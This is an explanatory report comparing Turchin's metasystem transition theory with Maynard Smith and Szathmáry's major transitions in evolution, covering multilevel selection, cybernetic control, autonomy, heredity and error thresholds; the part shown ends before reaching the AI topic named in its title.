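# Metasystem transitions, the major transitions in evolution, and AI as a proposed next transition

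## Background: levels of organization, selection, control and autonomy

Life is organized in levels. Molecules make up cells, cells make up animals and plants, and some animals live in colonies so integrated that biologists compare them with single bodies. Two theories try to explain how new levels arise. The Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin held that evolution advances when a new system forms that controls existing systems as its parts, which he called a metasystem transition. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry held that the largest steps in evolution, the major transitions, occur when there is a change in how life stores and passes on heritable information, often because units that once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger unit. Later writers have drawn on both theories to argue that machine intelligence, or a union of people with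 it, is the next such step.

An amoeba in a pond feeds itself, moves about, and divides into two amoebas once it has grown enough. Its line of descendants may continue indefinitely. A cell in a human liver also takes in food, carries its own genes and can divide, but it stays in place and divides mostly when the liver needs repair, and all its descendants die when the person does. The liver cell's remote ancestors lived much as the amoeba does. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe an animal as an organism that is also a colony of cells, descended from single cells that lived and reproduced on their own.

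Two things changed along the way. One is which cells leave descendants, a matter of natural selection. The other is what determines when a cell divides and what it does between divisions, a matter of control.

### Natural selection at more than one level

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do the same (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, swifter deer leave more offspring, which tend to be swift too, so the average deer gets faster over the generations. A set of things that meets the three conditions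 is called a Darwinian population.

The conditions are not restricted to animals, or even to living things. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* interprets Lewontin's 1985 restatement of them as a conditional: if they hold, evolution by natural selection may be expected to follow. Lewontin pointed out that the mechanism of inheritance makes no difference; cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. Selection also does not require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

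Even bare molecules can undergo natural selection. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, including one that resisted a substance that slows RNA synthesis. In the presence of that substance, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and the resistant variant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of variant to ordinary molecules grows more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes.

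The conditions don't specify the size of the thing that reproduces, so they can hold at several levels at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin found selection at three levels in house mice. Certain gene variants get into more than half of the working sperm of a male that carries one copy, so selection among chromosomes favors them. A mouse with two copies dies or is sterile, so selection among individual mice works against them. Where the variant causes sterility, a small population may end up with only double carriers and go extinct, which is selection among populations. Lewontin nonetheless complained that biologists in 1970 readily accepted selection on units other than the individual organism, although direct evidence for it was almost entirely missing.

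Cells within a body can also evolve by natural selection, because they acquire mutations, some mutants divide faster than their neighbours, and daughter cells inherit the mutations. An animal can therefore belong to one Darwinian population while its cells form another. This selection can result in cancer, in which a line of fast-dividing cells crowds out the normal ones and may kill the animal it depends on. *Cancer across the tree of life*, a review of tumours in many kinds of organism, treats the suppression of cell-level fitness as a requirement for having a multicellular body. Complex bodies have evolved at least seven times, once in animals and otherwise in fungi, plants and algae, so several lineages have met that requirement independently. The review describes cancer cells as "cheating", a term that, like "selfish" and "cooperation", is standard in this literature and refers to effects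 on reproduction without implying that cells have motives.

Biologists usually credit two features of development with limiting conflict among an animal's cells. First, an animal that starts from a single fertilized egg consists of near-identical cells, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Second, an animal that sets aside a separate line of germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, prevents its other cells from contributing to the next generation, so a mutation that makes a liver cell multiply gives that cell no lasting line of descent. Howe and colleagues, however, note that many organisms that can live only in multicellular form thrive without either feature, and so retain the potential for conflict among their cells. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a survey with the same title as Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book, the philosopher of science Samir Okasha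 argues more generally that a collective can evolve adaptations of its own only if selection between collectives outweighs selection among the units inside each one.

Selection among cells can also protect the animal. In the theory of immunity that Lewontin took from the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet, the body contains many types of cell, each making one antibody, and a foreign substance causes the matching type to multiply. Cancer illustrates well how selection can act at two levels, but whether this fully explains the disease is disputed. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, grant that it seems elegant to explain cancer as a lost balance between selection on cells and selection on organisms, but they argue that the gene-centred version common in cancer research has empirical problems.

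### Control and feedback

In cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in living things and machines, one system controls another when it restricts what the other does by selecting among the other's possible actions. The usual example is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value, and switches the heating on when the temperature falls too low. When the room has warmed enough, the thermostat switches the heating off. In this circular arrangement, called feedback, the effect of one action returns as information that determines the next.

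*Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, a page on the website of Principia Cybernetica, a project that continued Turchin's work, compares feedback with two other ways of steadying the room's temperature. A thick wall dampens swings in the weather, but it cannot keep the room warmer than the average temperature outside. With feedforward, an outdoor sensor starts the heating before the cold gets in, but the room will overheat if somebody has just switched on the oven. Feedback acts only after an error has appeared, but it corrects errors whatever their source, so they do not accumulate. In the terms of Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, all three methods reduce variety, because the room's temperature varies very little even though the weather varies a great deal. Under this law, a controller with more actions available can compensate for more kinds of disturbance.

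Turchin and three colleagues gave a more formal account in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*. They divide a control system into a controller and a controlled system. The controller may change the controlled system in any way, including destroying it, but the controlled system affects the controller only by changing the controller's representation of it. A room, for example, affects its thermostat only through the temperature reading. If two systems control each other, Turchin and his colleagues count two relations of control in opposite directions.

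A body regulates its cells through similar feedback loops. Lewontin wrote that when tissue is damaged, certain cells divide faster than usual until the repair is complete, then return to their normal rate; in a tumour this feedback has broken down. The signals come largely from other cells, and no organ stores the target. Turchin and his colleagues allow for such cases, since they hold that a goal may be "dissolved" in the construction of a system rather than located in an identifiable component. They also concede that their definition of control includes systems that most other writers would probably not describe that way. This breadth lets them describe a cell, a brain and a government in the same terms, but it also makes it harder to say what would not count as control.

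In a healthy animal, control and selection support each other. The paper *Cancer*, which approaches tumours through ecology, argues that the organism governs the form and multiplication of each cell, and so selection acts on the organism rather than the cell. But control and selection can each occur without the other. A thermostat controls a heater, though neither reproduces, and two strains of bacteria can compete in a flask with nothing controlling them. Much of the disagreement about what counts as a transition arises because Turchin started from control, while Maynard Smith and Szathmáry started from heredity and selection.

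### Three senses of autonomy

A liver cell has lost autonomy compared with an amoeba, but "lost autonomy" can mean at least three different things, and writers on transitions easily shift from one to another. This report uses the following division to keep later claims distinct. The division comes from neither theory.

- **Reproductive autonomy** is a part's ability to leave descendants of its own outside the whole.
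- **Behavioural autonomy** is the range of actions open to a part that the whole does not fix.
- **Independent survival** is a part's ability to stay alive when separated from the whole.

Cybernetic writers mostly have behaviour in mind. In *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition*, Cliff Joslyn (1992) wrote that control by the new system reduces the freedom of its parts, though perhaps without eliminating it. He described two extremes. In a gas at equilibrium, the molecules move with the greatest possible disorder while the pressure and temperature of the whole stay constant. In a machine, the structure forces each part along a fixed path. A living body lies somewhere between the two. Joslyn added that the whole may gain freedom and adaptability even as its parts lose theirs.

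Body cells can have some of the three kinds of autonomy without the others. A scavenging white blood cell crawls through the tissues and engulfs the bacteria it meets, so it keeps a good deal of behavioural autonomy, but none of its descendants outlive the body. A mature human red blood cell can survive for weeks in a refrigerated bag, but it cannot divide because it has no nucleus. An egg cell can found a line that outlasts the mother, although it does very little before fertilization and soon dies if left alone. A tumour cell has escaped the body's restraint on division but usually dies with the patient.

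Independent survival also depends on circumstances. Skin cells grow in a laboratory dish only because a technician supplies the warmth and nutrients that a body would otherwise provide. Cells can also multiply without having reproductive autonomy. The antibody-making cells may multiply enormously during an infection but leave no line of descent beyond the body. A prediction that people will lose autonomy inside some larger system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind. People might remain free to have children while the system narrowed what they could do from day to day, or they might keep wide freedom of action but be unable to live without the system.

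### Where the two theories came from

Turchin trained in theoretical physics, turned to computing in the 1960s and created the programming language Refal. He wrote his book in 1970, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin*. A Soviet publisher accepted it, then dropped it after Turchin came under attack for his political activity. It first appeared in New York as *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977), the same year the Soviet authorities expelled him. He wanted to bring the growth of complexity, from the first living cells to modern scientific theories, under uniform laws. The opening chapter, *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, takes variation and selection as the "basic law of evolution" without arguing for it, so he was not trying to replace Darwin. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry took on a narrower puzzle in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*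 (1995): why units that once copied themselves independently, and that selection should have made selfish, came to cooperate in a larger whole without tearing it apart. Their collaboration began in 1992, when Maynard Smith wrote to Szathmáry, his former student, that nobody could write such a book alone, according to EMBO (2020), the European life-science organization.

Turchin's followers did not see the two as rivals. The Principia Cybernetica Project, which Turchin ran with Joslyn and Francis Heylighen, set out to build a complete philosophy on the metasystem transition (Principia Cybernetica Web, *Metasystem Transition Theory*). *Biological Evolution*, a project web page (Joslyn and Heylighen 1992, revised August 1995), lists the origin of life, the complex cell, the multicellular organism and sexual reproduction as metasystem transitions, and refers readers to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's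 then-new book for a detailed treatment. The page does not show that each of these events produced a new level of control.

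## Turchin's view: a transition is a new level of control

In the preface to his 1977 book, Turchin recalled that he first used the idea of a metasystem transition to analyse the sign systems of science, and then found that it could order the whole history of life. His definition has to cover both subjects, so it does not mention genes or organisms.

### The definition

*The Metasystem Transition*, a 1993 Principia Cybernetica page by Turchin and Joslyn, begins its definition with a system S of any kind that can be copied, possibly with variation. If the copies become parts of a new system, S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production, then S′ is a metasystem with respect to S, and its formation is a metasystem transition. If the process repeats from S′, it builds a hierarchy of control level by level.

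The scope of a transition is the system S it starts from, and its scale is the number of such systems the new whole brings together. When cells form an animal, the scope is one cell and the scale is the number of cells. A transition can also happen to one component of a larger system while the rest stays the same. In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of the 1977 book, Turchin contrasted transitions at the highest level of control, which transform the whole system, with transitions "in the provinces". The latter improve some low-level part, and their effects weaken with each level above it.

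A second version of the definition ignores structure and considers only activities. Let A be the activity at the top level of control in some system. If a new activity A′ appears that controls A, a transition has occurred, and the formula for it is "control of A = A′". This helps when nobody knows exactly how the system works inside, as with most of the brain in Turchin's day. Turchin, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, used the formula to order the early stages of animal life, and his next chapter continued the series to human society:

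- Control of position = movement. Cilia and flagella set parts of a cell in motion, where before their position was random.
- Control of movement = irritability, or the simple reflex. A change in the surroundings now triggers the movement.
- Control of irritability = the complex reflex. A nerve net comes between stimulus and muscle, so the response also depends on the animal's internal state.
- Control of reflexes = associating. The animal forms new connections during its life, like Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal that came with food.
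- Control of associating = thinking. A person can connect two things that have never occurred together.
- Control of thinking = culture. Language and shared knowledge shape how people think.

Turchin illustrated the step to thinking with a dog, a bench and a fence. The dog knows that the bench can move, and if somebody puts it beside the fence, the dog will climb on it and jump over. But an untrained dog does not drag the bench there because, in Turchin's account, it cannot imagine the bench beside the fence as a goal. By contrast, a person who needs to drive a nail and has no hammer may use a bronze bust of Napoleon, despite having no experience that connects busts with nails. Turchin called this account of thought a hypothesis and conceded that apes, which stack boxes to reach food, have the beginnings of the same ability.

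### Cells, conscripts and compilers

Principia Cybernetica treats the origin of multicellular organisms as the classic example. S is a cell that can live alone, cell division supplies the copies, and S′ is the body. The control mechanism is harder to identify, because at first no separate part of the body does the controlling. The cells are controlled only by whatever holds them together, which limits where a cell can go but hardly selects among the things it can do. Hormones and nerves take over control much later, after the cells have specialized and formed tissues and organs.

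Although this example fits the structural version of the definition better than any other does, it does not fit the functional version. Turchin wrote in 1977 that the joining of cells was a purely structural change and had no description in functional terms. A single cell already responds to stimuli, and joining cells together lets that type of activity develop much further but adds no new type at the top. The list above, which runs from movement to culture, therefore has no line for multicellular bodies. The two versions of the definition do not pick out the same events.

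With an army, the fit is nearly the reverse. Principia Cybernetica gives no formula for an army, but "control of fighting = command" is an easy one to supply. The structural definition fits more loosely. S is an individual conscript, and since nobody copies conscripts, "copies" has to mean a supply of similar people. Officers control what the conscripts do, but they control the "production" of conscripts only in the sense that training turns civilians into soldiers. The units that come together are individual recruits, so the society that raises the army is not the scope of the transition. Turchin (1991), in *Integration and differentiation*, added that a control system often consists of modified versions of the parts it controls. Officers are soldiers with special training, much as nerve cells are specialized cells.

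Turchin's definition doesn't require a metasystem to last, or its parts to stop leaving descendants of their own. A transition in his sense can therefore reverse within a few years, as when an army disbands.

Computers are a nonliving example. In a mechanical calculator, the highest activity is arithmetic, and a person chooses each operation. A computer that follows John von Neumann's idea of storing programs as data still does arithmetic, but a program determines each operation, so there are two levels of control. Fortran, an early programming language that did not depend on a particular machine, added a third level, in which a compiler translates the programmer's Fortran code into the program that the machine runs. Principia Cybernetica places the human user above all three.

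A compiler controls a program in only one of the two ways in the definition. It determines how the program is made but usually plays no part once the program is running. The Fortran text also determines what the compiler produces, so one could argue that the text belongs at the top instead. Such questions arise because "control" covers both making a thing and steering it, and something can do one without the other.

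### Branching growth of the penultimate level

Turchin thought that a control system begins to form while the parts it will control are still few, although the definition may suggest that many similar systems accumulate first. Most of the multiplication comes afterwards, because additional parts become useful only then. He called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, where the penultimate level is the one directly below the new controller.

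Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explains why a transition must start with few parts. Trial and error must find a combination of parts that works, and the number of combinations rises very steeply with the number of parts. Ten parts with two possible states each have 1,024 joint states, while a hundred such parts have more than 10³⁰. Once a workable arrangement exists, the system can add parts to it. A larger and more varied set of parts makes a better controller worth having, and a better controller makes still more parts useful, so both grow until the system reaches a new equilibrium. A transition should therefore begin slowly, speed up and level off.

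One of the page's examples is the genetic code. After a way of coding proteins with four nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA and RNA) appeared, molecules grew to many thousands of units. Similarly, after cells that could cooperate appeared, bodies grew from a few cells to the size of today's animals. Turchin also applied the law to the human brain. There the controlled level consists of the structures that form associations, and he took the great expansion of the cerebral cortex as the multiplication the law predicts.

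The parts usually diversify as they multiply. Unlike a cell that lives alone, a cell in a body can drop the functions that other cells perform, and some cells become muscle while others become nerve. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, called this differentiation typical but not necessary.

People who already accepted the law chose all of these cases to illustrate it. Turchin and his colleagues did not specify how fast the growth should be or how long it could take to begin. If a metasystem continues to have few parts, a defender of the law can always reply that the growth has not started yet.

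### Does a transition need copies?

Branching growth makes most sense if a transition involves many similar parts, but Turchin and his collaborators were inconsistent about whether it must. In 1977 Turchin described a transition as multiplication followed by integration. Sharov turned this into two requirements: the original system duplicates, and then something establishes control over the copies. But Principia Cybernetica sets the minimal scale of a transition at one, so a new level of control over a single, uncopied system still counts.

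Whether a transition requires multiple copies of the controlled system affects which cases count. A stored program can control a single arithmetic unit, so if copies are required, the step from calculator to computer is not a transition, and other examples may fail too. If copies are not required, branching growth no longer follows from the definition and becomes a separate claim, which might be true of bodies but not of machines.

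Sharov widened the definition in another way, by recognizing "heterogeneous" transitions, in which dissimilar organisms join in symbiosis, as well as "homogeneous" ones, in which the parts are copies of one original. In a symbiosis, often neither partner is obviously in charge. He held that both kinds of transition succeed only if cooperation between the parts is evolutionarily stable, meaning that natural selection does not favour parts that stop cooperating. Turchin's definition requires a controller but does not include this condition.

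### Heylighen's version: constraint instead of control

In 1995 Francis Heylighen proposed a definition of a metasystem that does not mention copies. He defined variety as the range of different states or things that a situation allows, and a system as a constraint on variety. For example, cars could use either side of the road, but a traffic rule restricts them to one. He distinguished variety, which is static, from variation, which is change over time, and defined a metasystem as a constrained variation of constrained variety. This means that the lower system restricts what can happen, that restriction can change, and something limits how it changes.

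Learning fits this description well. An inborn reflex is a constraint that ties a stimulus to one response. In an animal that learns, this tie can change, and the animal's experience determines which new ties form.

This version removes the conflict over copies, since the number of parts no longer matters. It also makes control a special case, constraint by a separate system, so a theorist need not find a controller in a clump of cells that merely stick together. Heylighen used it to separate metasystems from supersystems, which are larger systems made of smaller ones. This distinction would exclude some of Turchin's weaker examples. Turchin counted the first spear with a stone point as a metasystem transition because its maker combined two things into one system. But the tie between point and shaft does not vary while the spear is in use, so by Heylighen's definition the spear appears to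 be only a supersystem. Heylighen also treated a transition as a phase of faster change within a continuous growth of variety, so nobody has to name the moment when the new level began.

The theory starts from control, but in the case of sex it leads to a metasystem without a controller. Principia Cybernetica, citing Heylighen's paper, identifies the species as the metasystem that emerges when organisms begin to recombine their genes, yet no part of a species restricts what the other parts do. Principia Cybernetica also says that no sexual organism really reproduces, because its offspring always differ from it genetically, and that only the species as a whole maintains and reproduces itself. This is a strange use of "reproduce", because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require only that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and the offspring of sexual organisms do.

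### One pattern or too many?

Turchin's view is attractive mainly because it describes very different changes in the same few words. Turchin extended it from brains to the history of technology. Hunters and gatherers took plants and animals as they found them, whereas farmers controlled their supply. Smelting gave people control over the materials for their tools, engines later controlled the movement of machines, and automation now controls the engines. He compared industrial materials with living tissue, engines with muscles, and automatic control with the nervous system. He explained the likeness by claiming that all development proceeds by metasystem transitions, the "universal quantum of development". He did not attribute it to a common mechanism, because the causes in biology and technology were entirely different.

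The stages of the nervous system are probably the best evidence for the view. At each stage, a lower activity continues after the change and a higher activity modifies it. For example, a dog that has learned to salivate at a whistle still salivates at food. These changes took place within individual animals, so a theory concerned only with separate organisms joining together would miss them, although few people would deny that learning was a large step in evolution. Heylighen and Joslyn (1995) also claimed in *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions* that the theory can help predict the next level of organization, and Turchin forecast that people would one day join their nervous systems.

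The formula excludes very little. Adding a timer to a garden sprinkler counts as a metasystem transition (control of watering = timing), and so does appointing a foreman over one worker. Turchin himself counted the appearance of any tool for working on objects that nobody had worked on before. He also assumed that every qualitative change results from a transition at some level. Anyone who shares that assumption, and is not required to know the system's structure, can find a transition behind any novelty by describing the new activity as control of an old one.

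The term has since broadened further. *Evolution of complexity*, from CLEA, the Brussels research centre that continues the project's work, applies it to every new level of complexity, including elementary particles, atoms, organisms and societies. But it is hard to say what does the controlling in an atom. Loren Graham, who wrote the foreword to Turchin's book, expected as early as 1977 that critics would ask whether readers could clearly understand the term.

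This looseness also undermines Principia Cybernetica's proposal that transitions provide an objective, quantitative measure of evolution. Such a measure needs units that different observers would count the same way. The page counts two transitions between the calculator and Fortran, but someone who included the simpler programming aids that came before Fortran would count more.

A defender of Turchin can accept that the sprinkler timer is a transition but deny that it is an important one, because it happened at the periphery. The formula would then identify new levels of control, and further tests would determine which of them matter. One candidate is Turchin's statement that in a transition something once fixed by external conditions becomes variable, so that trial and error can work on it. Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin added another, the gain in freedom and adaptability for the whole that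 Joslyn had noted in 1992. A foreman who only forbids things would fail both tests, while one who tries new ways of working and keeps the successful ones might pass. Branching growth could serve as a third test.

Turchin accepted that an anthill is a metasystem, so integrated that its members cannot live outside it. He still called it a "blind alley", because ants interact only in their lowest functions and their union opened up no fundamentally new possibilities. Human society, in contrast, joined people at the level of thought through language, and Turchin considered it a step comparable only to the origin of life.

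The reply makes the theory less trivial, but the tests it adds are matters of degree. A gardener with a timer can run twelve sprinklers, while a gardener with a tap might manage two, so branching growth occurs even in this case. The judgment about ants also depends on what ant societies did or failed to do over the millions of years after they formed, and nobody has such evidence when a new controller first appears.

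## Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's view: a transition changes how heritable information is passed on

Turchin's definition starts from a controller, whereas Maynard Smith and Szathmáry started by asking why some lines of descent have become so much more complex over roughly 3.5 billion years. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) mentions chance as a possible null hypothesis. Living things cannot be simpler than some minimum, so even if complexity went up and down at random, its average would drift away from that minimum. The two biologists proposed a more specific cause in their 1995 book and in a *Nature* article the same year: complexity may have grown through a series of events that changed how living things store and transmit information.

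*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler and more complex organisms coexist after a transition. Bacteria, for example, still flourish almost everywhere.

### The eight transitions

The 1995 list has eight entries, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* and Information Philosopher's *The Major Transitions* give in nearly the same words. Each entry names only what came before and after the transition. The last column below is an interpretation that follows Szathmáry's 2015 table where the two lists overlap. Prokaryotes, such as bacteria, are cells without a nucleus. Eukaryotes, which include all animals, plants and fungi, have cells with a nucleus and other internal structures called organelles.

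| Before | After | What changed in storing or passing on information |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | The molecules in a compartment pass to its daughters as a group |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Linked genes replicate together and reach the next cell as a set |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA genes and protein enzymes | DNA stores the information, and a genetic code relates it to proteins |
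| Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes | The genomes of once-separate cells work together, and a nucleus separates the reading of genes from the making of proteins |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Offspring receive a new combination of genes from two parents |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Dividing cells pass on which genes are active, as well as the genes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with nonreproductive castes | Signals and social learning carry information among members |
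| Primate societies | Human societies | Language carries an open-ended range of messages between generations |

### What the transitions have in common

Three features recur in the list. Units that could reproduce on their own before a transition can reproduce only as parts of something larger after it. The parts divide the work among themselves. A new way of passing on information also appears, at least in rudimentary form. Szathmáry insists that nobody claimed that every transition has all three features, or that each feature is equally important in every transition.

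Genes clearly lost the ability to reproduce independently when they became linked in chromosomes, as did the bacteria that became mitochondria, the organelles that supply most of a eukaryotic cell's energy. People did not stop reproducing as individuals when they began to talk, and *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* counts language as failing this criterion. Sex is a doubtful case. A sexual organism needs a partner, so in a sense it can no longer reproduce alone. But a mating pair does not become a building block of something larger, as a cell does, and it produces individual offspring rather than new mating pairs.

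*Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* treats the genetic code, like language, as a change in how information is transmitted that created no new unit of selection. Szathmáry disagrees. In his hypothetical scenario, two lines of early cells have partly different codes, so each can build some amino acids into its proteins that the other cannot. If both systems ended up in one cell, the amino acids specific to each would spread through all the cell's proteins, including the enzymes that make the other system work. Neither system could then replicate without the other. On this account the code did unite independent units, though they were networks of molecules rather than organisms. Because the scenario starts with two working codes, it is better at explaining how a code could expand than how the first one arose.

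The other two features also fit some transitions poorly. Sex can begin with partners that contribute similar cells, so the division of labour between egg and sperm came later. A new form of inheritance is hard to find in colonies, because ants and bees still pass on their genes through eggs and sperm, and many animals without sterile workers also signal and learn from one another.

### Why selection among the parts does not break up the whole

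A gene that replicates faster than its neighbours can spread even if it harms the cell they share. In *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (1995), a review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book for Times Higher Education, the biologist Mark Pagel treated such conflict as the central puzzle. The later success of complex organisms does not solve it. Cosma Shalizi explains in *Major Transitions Minor* that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry required every small step to be advantageous when it happened, although the early advantage could differ from the one that eventually made the transition important.

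This rule is demanding, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry could not always meet it. They identified the loss of the rigid cell wall as the step that made the eukaryotic cell possible, but they had no convincing explanation of why losing it would have helped. Shalizi reports that they resorted to suggesting that an ancestor survived, crippled, after a rival's chemicals destroyed its wall. He found their account of how units join together much more solid than their account of how replication changed.

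That account begins with an immediate gain, which Maynard Smith and Szathmáry compared to rowing. Two men with an oar each can move a boat forward, while one man with one oar goes round in circles. The example slightly understates the problem of free-riding, because a rower who stops pulling also holds himself back. In many groups, a member can leave the work to others and still share the benefits.

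Szathmáry's 2015 paper includes a less convenient case, in which early humans competed with other animals to scavenge large carcasses. Two people might have no chance of driving the animals off, ten might manage it, and a twentieth might add very little. The benefit to the group therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the number of helpers rises. On the steep part of the curve, one more helper may gain more by joining in than by holding back, so some cooperation can persist without punishment or repeated dealings between the same people. If every helper added the same small amount, as in the usual many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, each person would always do better by holding back.

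A gain from cooperation is probably not enough, and the *Nature* article held that relatedness is likely to be necessary too. An animal's cells meet this condition because they are nearly identical genetically. A liver cell that does not multiply loses little in evolutionary terms, since egg and sperm cells pass on the same genes. Shalizi credits this argument to John Tyler Bonner and Richard Dawkins. Relatedness cannot explain why a host cell and a mitochondrion stay together, since they are not relatives. According to Szathmáry, the main safeguard in such unions is fairness in reproduction, meaning that neither partner multiplies at the other's expense.

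The stochastic corrector, a model that Szathmáry helped to develop in the 1980s, shows how selection could maintain a balance between genes even before they replicate in step. Suppose an early cell needs two kinds of gene, A and B, and A replicates faster, so its share grows inside every cell. Suppose also that a cell with four copies of A and two of B divides into daughters with three genes each, distributed at random. In 60 percent of such divisions, both daughters get two copies of A and one of B. In the other 40 percent, one daughter gets three copies of A and no B, and dies, while the other gets one A and two B, a larger share of B than the parent had. Cells with a good mixture grow and divide faster, so selection among cells can offset the faster replication of A within them.

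The result depends on each cell having few copies of each gene. With thousands of copies, both daughters would get nearly the same mixture, leaving little difference for selection to act on. Each cell must also have one parent and take in no genes from other cells. A chromosome makes a daughter much less likely to lack A or B, because the two genes then replicate together and every daughter that receives the chromosome has both. Long chromosomes take longer to replicate than loose genes, but in the model they could spread despite this disadvantage.

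Division of labour increases what the parts gain by staying together. Szathmáry's best example is the split between DNA and proteins. Before the genetic code, RNA molecules had to both replicate and do the cell's chemical work. A larger set of RNA building blocks would have made the molecules better catalysts but harder to copy accurately, so the best compromise was a small set. Proteins don't replicate, so they didn't face this trade-off. Once DNA stored the information and proteins did the chemical work, proteins could take on a much wider range of functions.

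A union can outlast these advantages because its parts may lose the ability to separate. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. It explains how a union persists, but not how it began. Pagel notes that a mitochondrion would die if released from its cell, and the merged genetic codes in Szathmáry's scenario could not separate again. The irreversibility is "contingent" because it results from accidents of history that the original union did not require. For example, genes that a part no longer needs may mutate, disappear, or move to another part of the whole.

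Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also appealed to "central control", which in Pagel's account means the power of an organism's other genes to suppress a selfish one. Turchin would have meant something rather different by the phrase. For example, a gene on the Y chromosome may cause its carrier to father mostly sons. As males become common, the average daughter leaves more offspring than the average son, so a gene elsewhere in the genome that silences the Y-chromosome gene and restores daughters will spread. Pagel wrote in 1995 that such suppressors evolve so fast that they had defeated most attempts outside the laboratory to control pests by releasing genes that distort the sex ratio.

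This suppression has no central controller. The suppressor gene can sit on any of several chromosomes, measures nothing, and spreads only because it leaves more copies of itself. This is closer to Heylighen's constraint without a separate controller than to a thermostat or a general. For Turchin, a new controller makes an event a transition, whereas Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used control, such as this suppression, to explain why a union persists after other causes have formed it.

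### Limited and unlimited heredity

Some systems of inheritance allow only a little evolution because they can pass on only a few types. Heredity is limited if there are far fewer of these types than individuals. It is effectively unlimited if the possible types far outnumber the individuals that have ever lived.

DNA has four chemical letters, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible messages of two letters, about a million of ten letters, and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ of a hundred letters. If 10³⁰ cells had been alive at every moment for 3.5 billion years, with new ones replacing them every hour, the total would be about 3 × 10⁴³ cells. Evolution could therefore have tried only a tiny fraction of the hundred-letter messages, and most genes are longer than that. A heritable chemical state with three stable forms allows only three messages, so selection soon runs out of alternatives.

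The same shift can happen outside the DNA sequence. A cell that can pass on whether one gene is active can transmit either of two states to its daughters. With 200 genes that can independently be on or off, it can again transmit about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Many of those combinations would kill the cell, but more than enough remain for the different tissues of a complex body.

Long messages are useful only if they can be copied accurately. With a 1 percent chance of error at each letter, a message of 100 letters is copied correctly about 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 letters only about four times in 100,000. Selection can preserve the correct message despite these errors, but only up to a certain length. If the correct message multiplies ten times as fast as its faulty copies, the limit at this error rate is about 229 letters. In longer messages, errors accumulate faster than selection removes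 them. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit in 1971 as an error threshold.

The threshold connects the two halves of the theory, at least for early life. Szathmáry argues that inaccurate copying would have let selection maintain only single short genes, which competed with one another. To hold more information, early life needed several genes to coexist, which required some way to stop the fastest replicator from displacing the rest. Eigen proposed a ring in which each gene helps the next replicate. But a parasitic gene that received help and gave none would replicate faster than the others and ruin the ring. Compartments, as in the stochastic corrector, are one possible solution.

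### Language, and what might come after it

Animal calls mostly resemble limited heredity. A species with ten calls that it uses one at a time has ten messages. A person with a thousand words can arrange them in 10³⁰ strings of ten, and if only one string in a billion billion made sense, a trillion sentences would remain. Language is last on the list because it is the most recent inheritance system with such a range. Szathmáry credits it with making possible both cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it has learned, and a negotiated division of labour. People can agree on who will do what, whereas a cell acquires its role during development.

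Szathmáry does not think human society is a new individual in the way that a beehive may be, because families and local groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense. He sees another kind of transition in the competition among groups with different customs, where people imitate the more successful groups and so spread their customs. He compares this to the way bacteria pick up genes from one another. He also regards grandmothers as a sort of nonreproductive caste, which makes humans "weakly eusocial" (ant and termite colonies are eusocial). That comparison seems strained, since grandmothers have already had children and most worker ants never do. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), an introduction that Szathmáry co-wrote, still describes the idea of society as a new individual as controversial.

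Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list omits the nervous system, which would come before language and on which Turchin built most of his scheme. According to Shalizi, they left it out because they did not feel competent to write about it. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, argue that it belongs on the list. The nervous system changed how cells in a body exchange information, and it eventually led to social and cultural heredity. Jablonka and Lamb also object more broadly that the 1995 account concentrated on DNA until it reached language. Their objection seems fair, since Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's own test for a transition is a change in how information is passed on.

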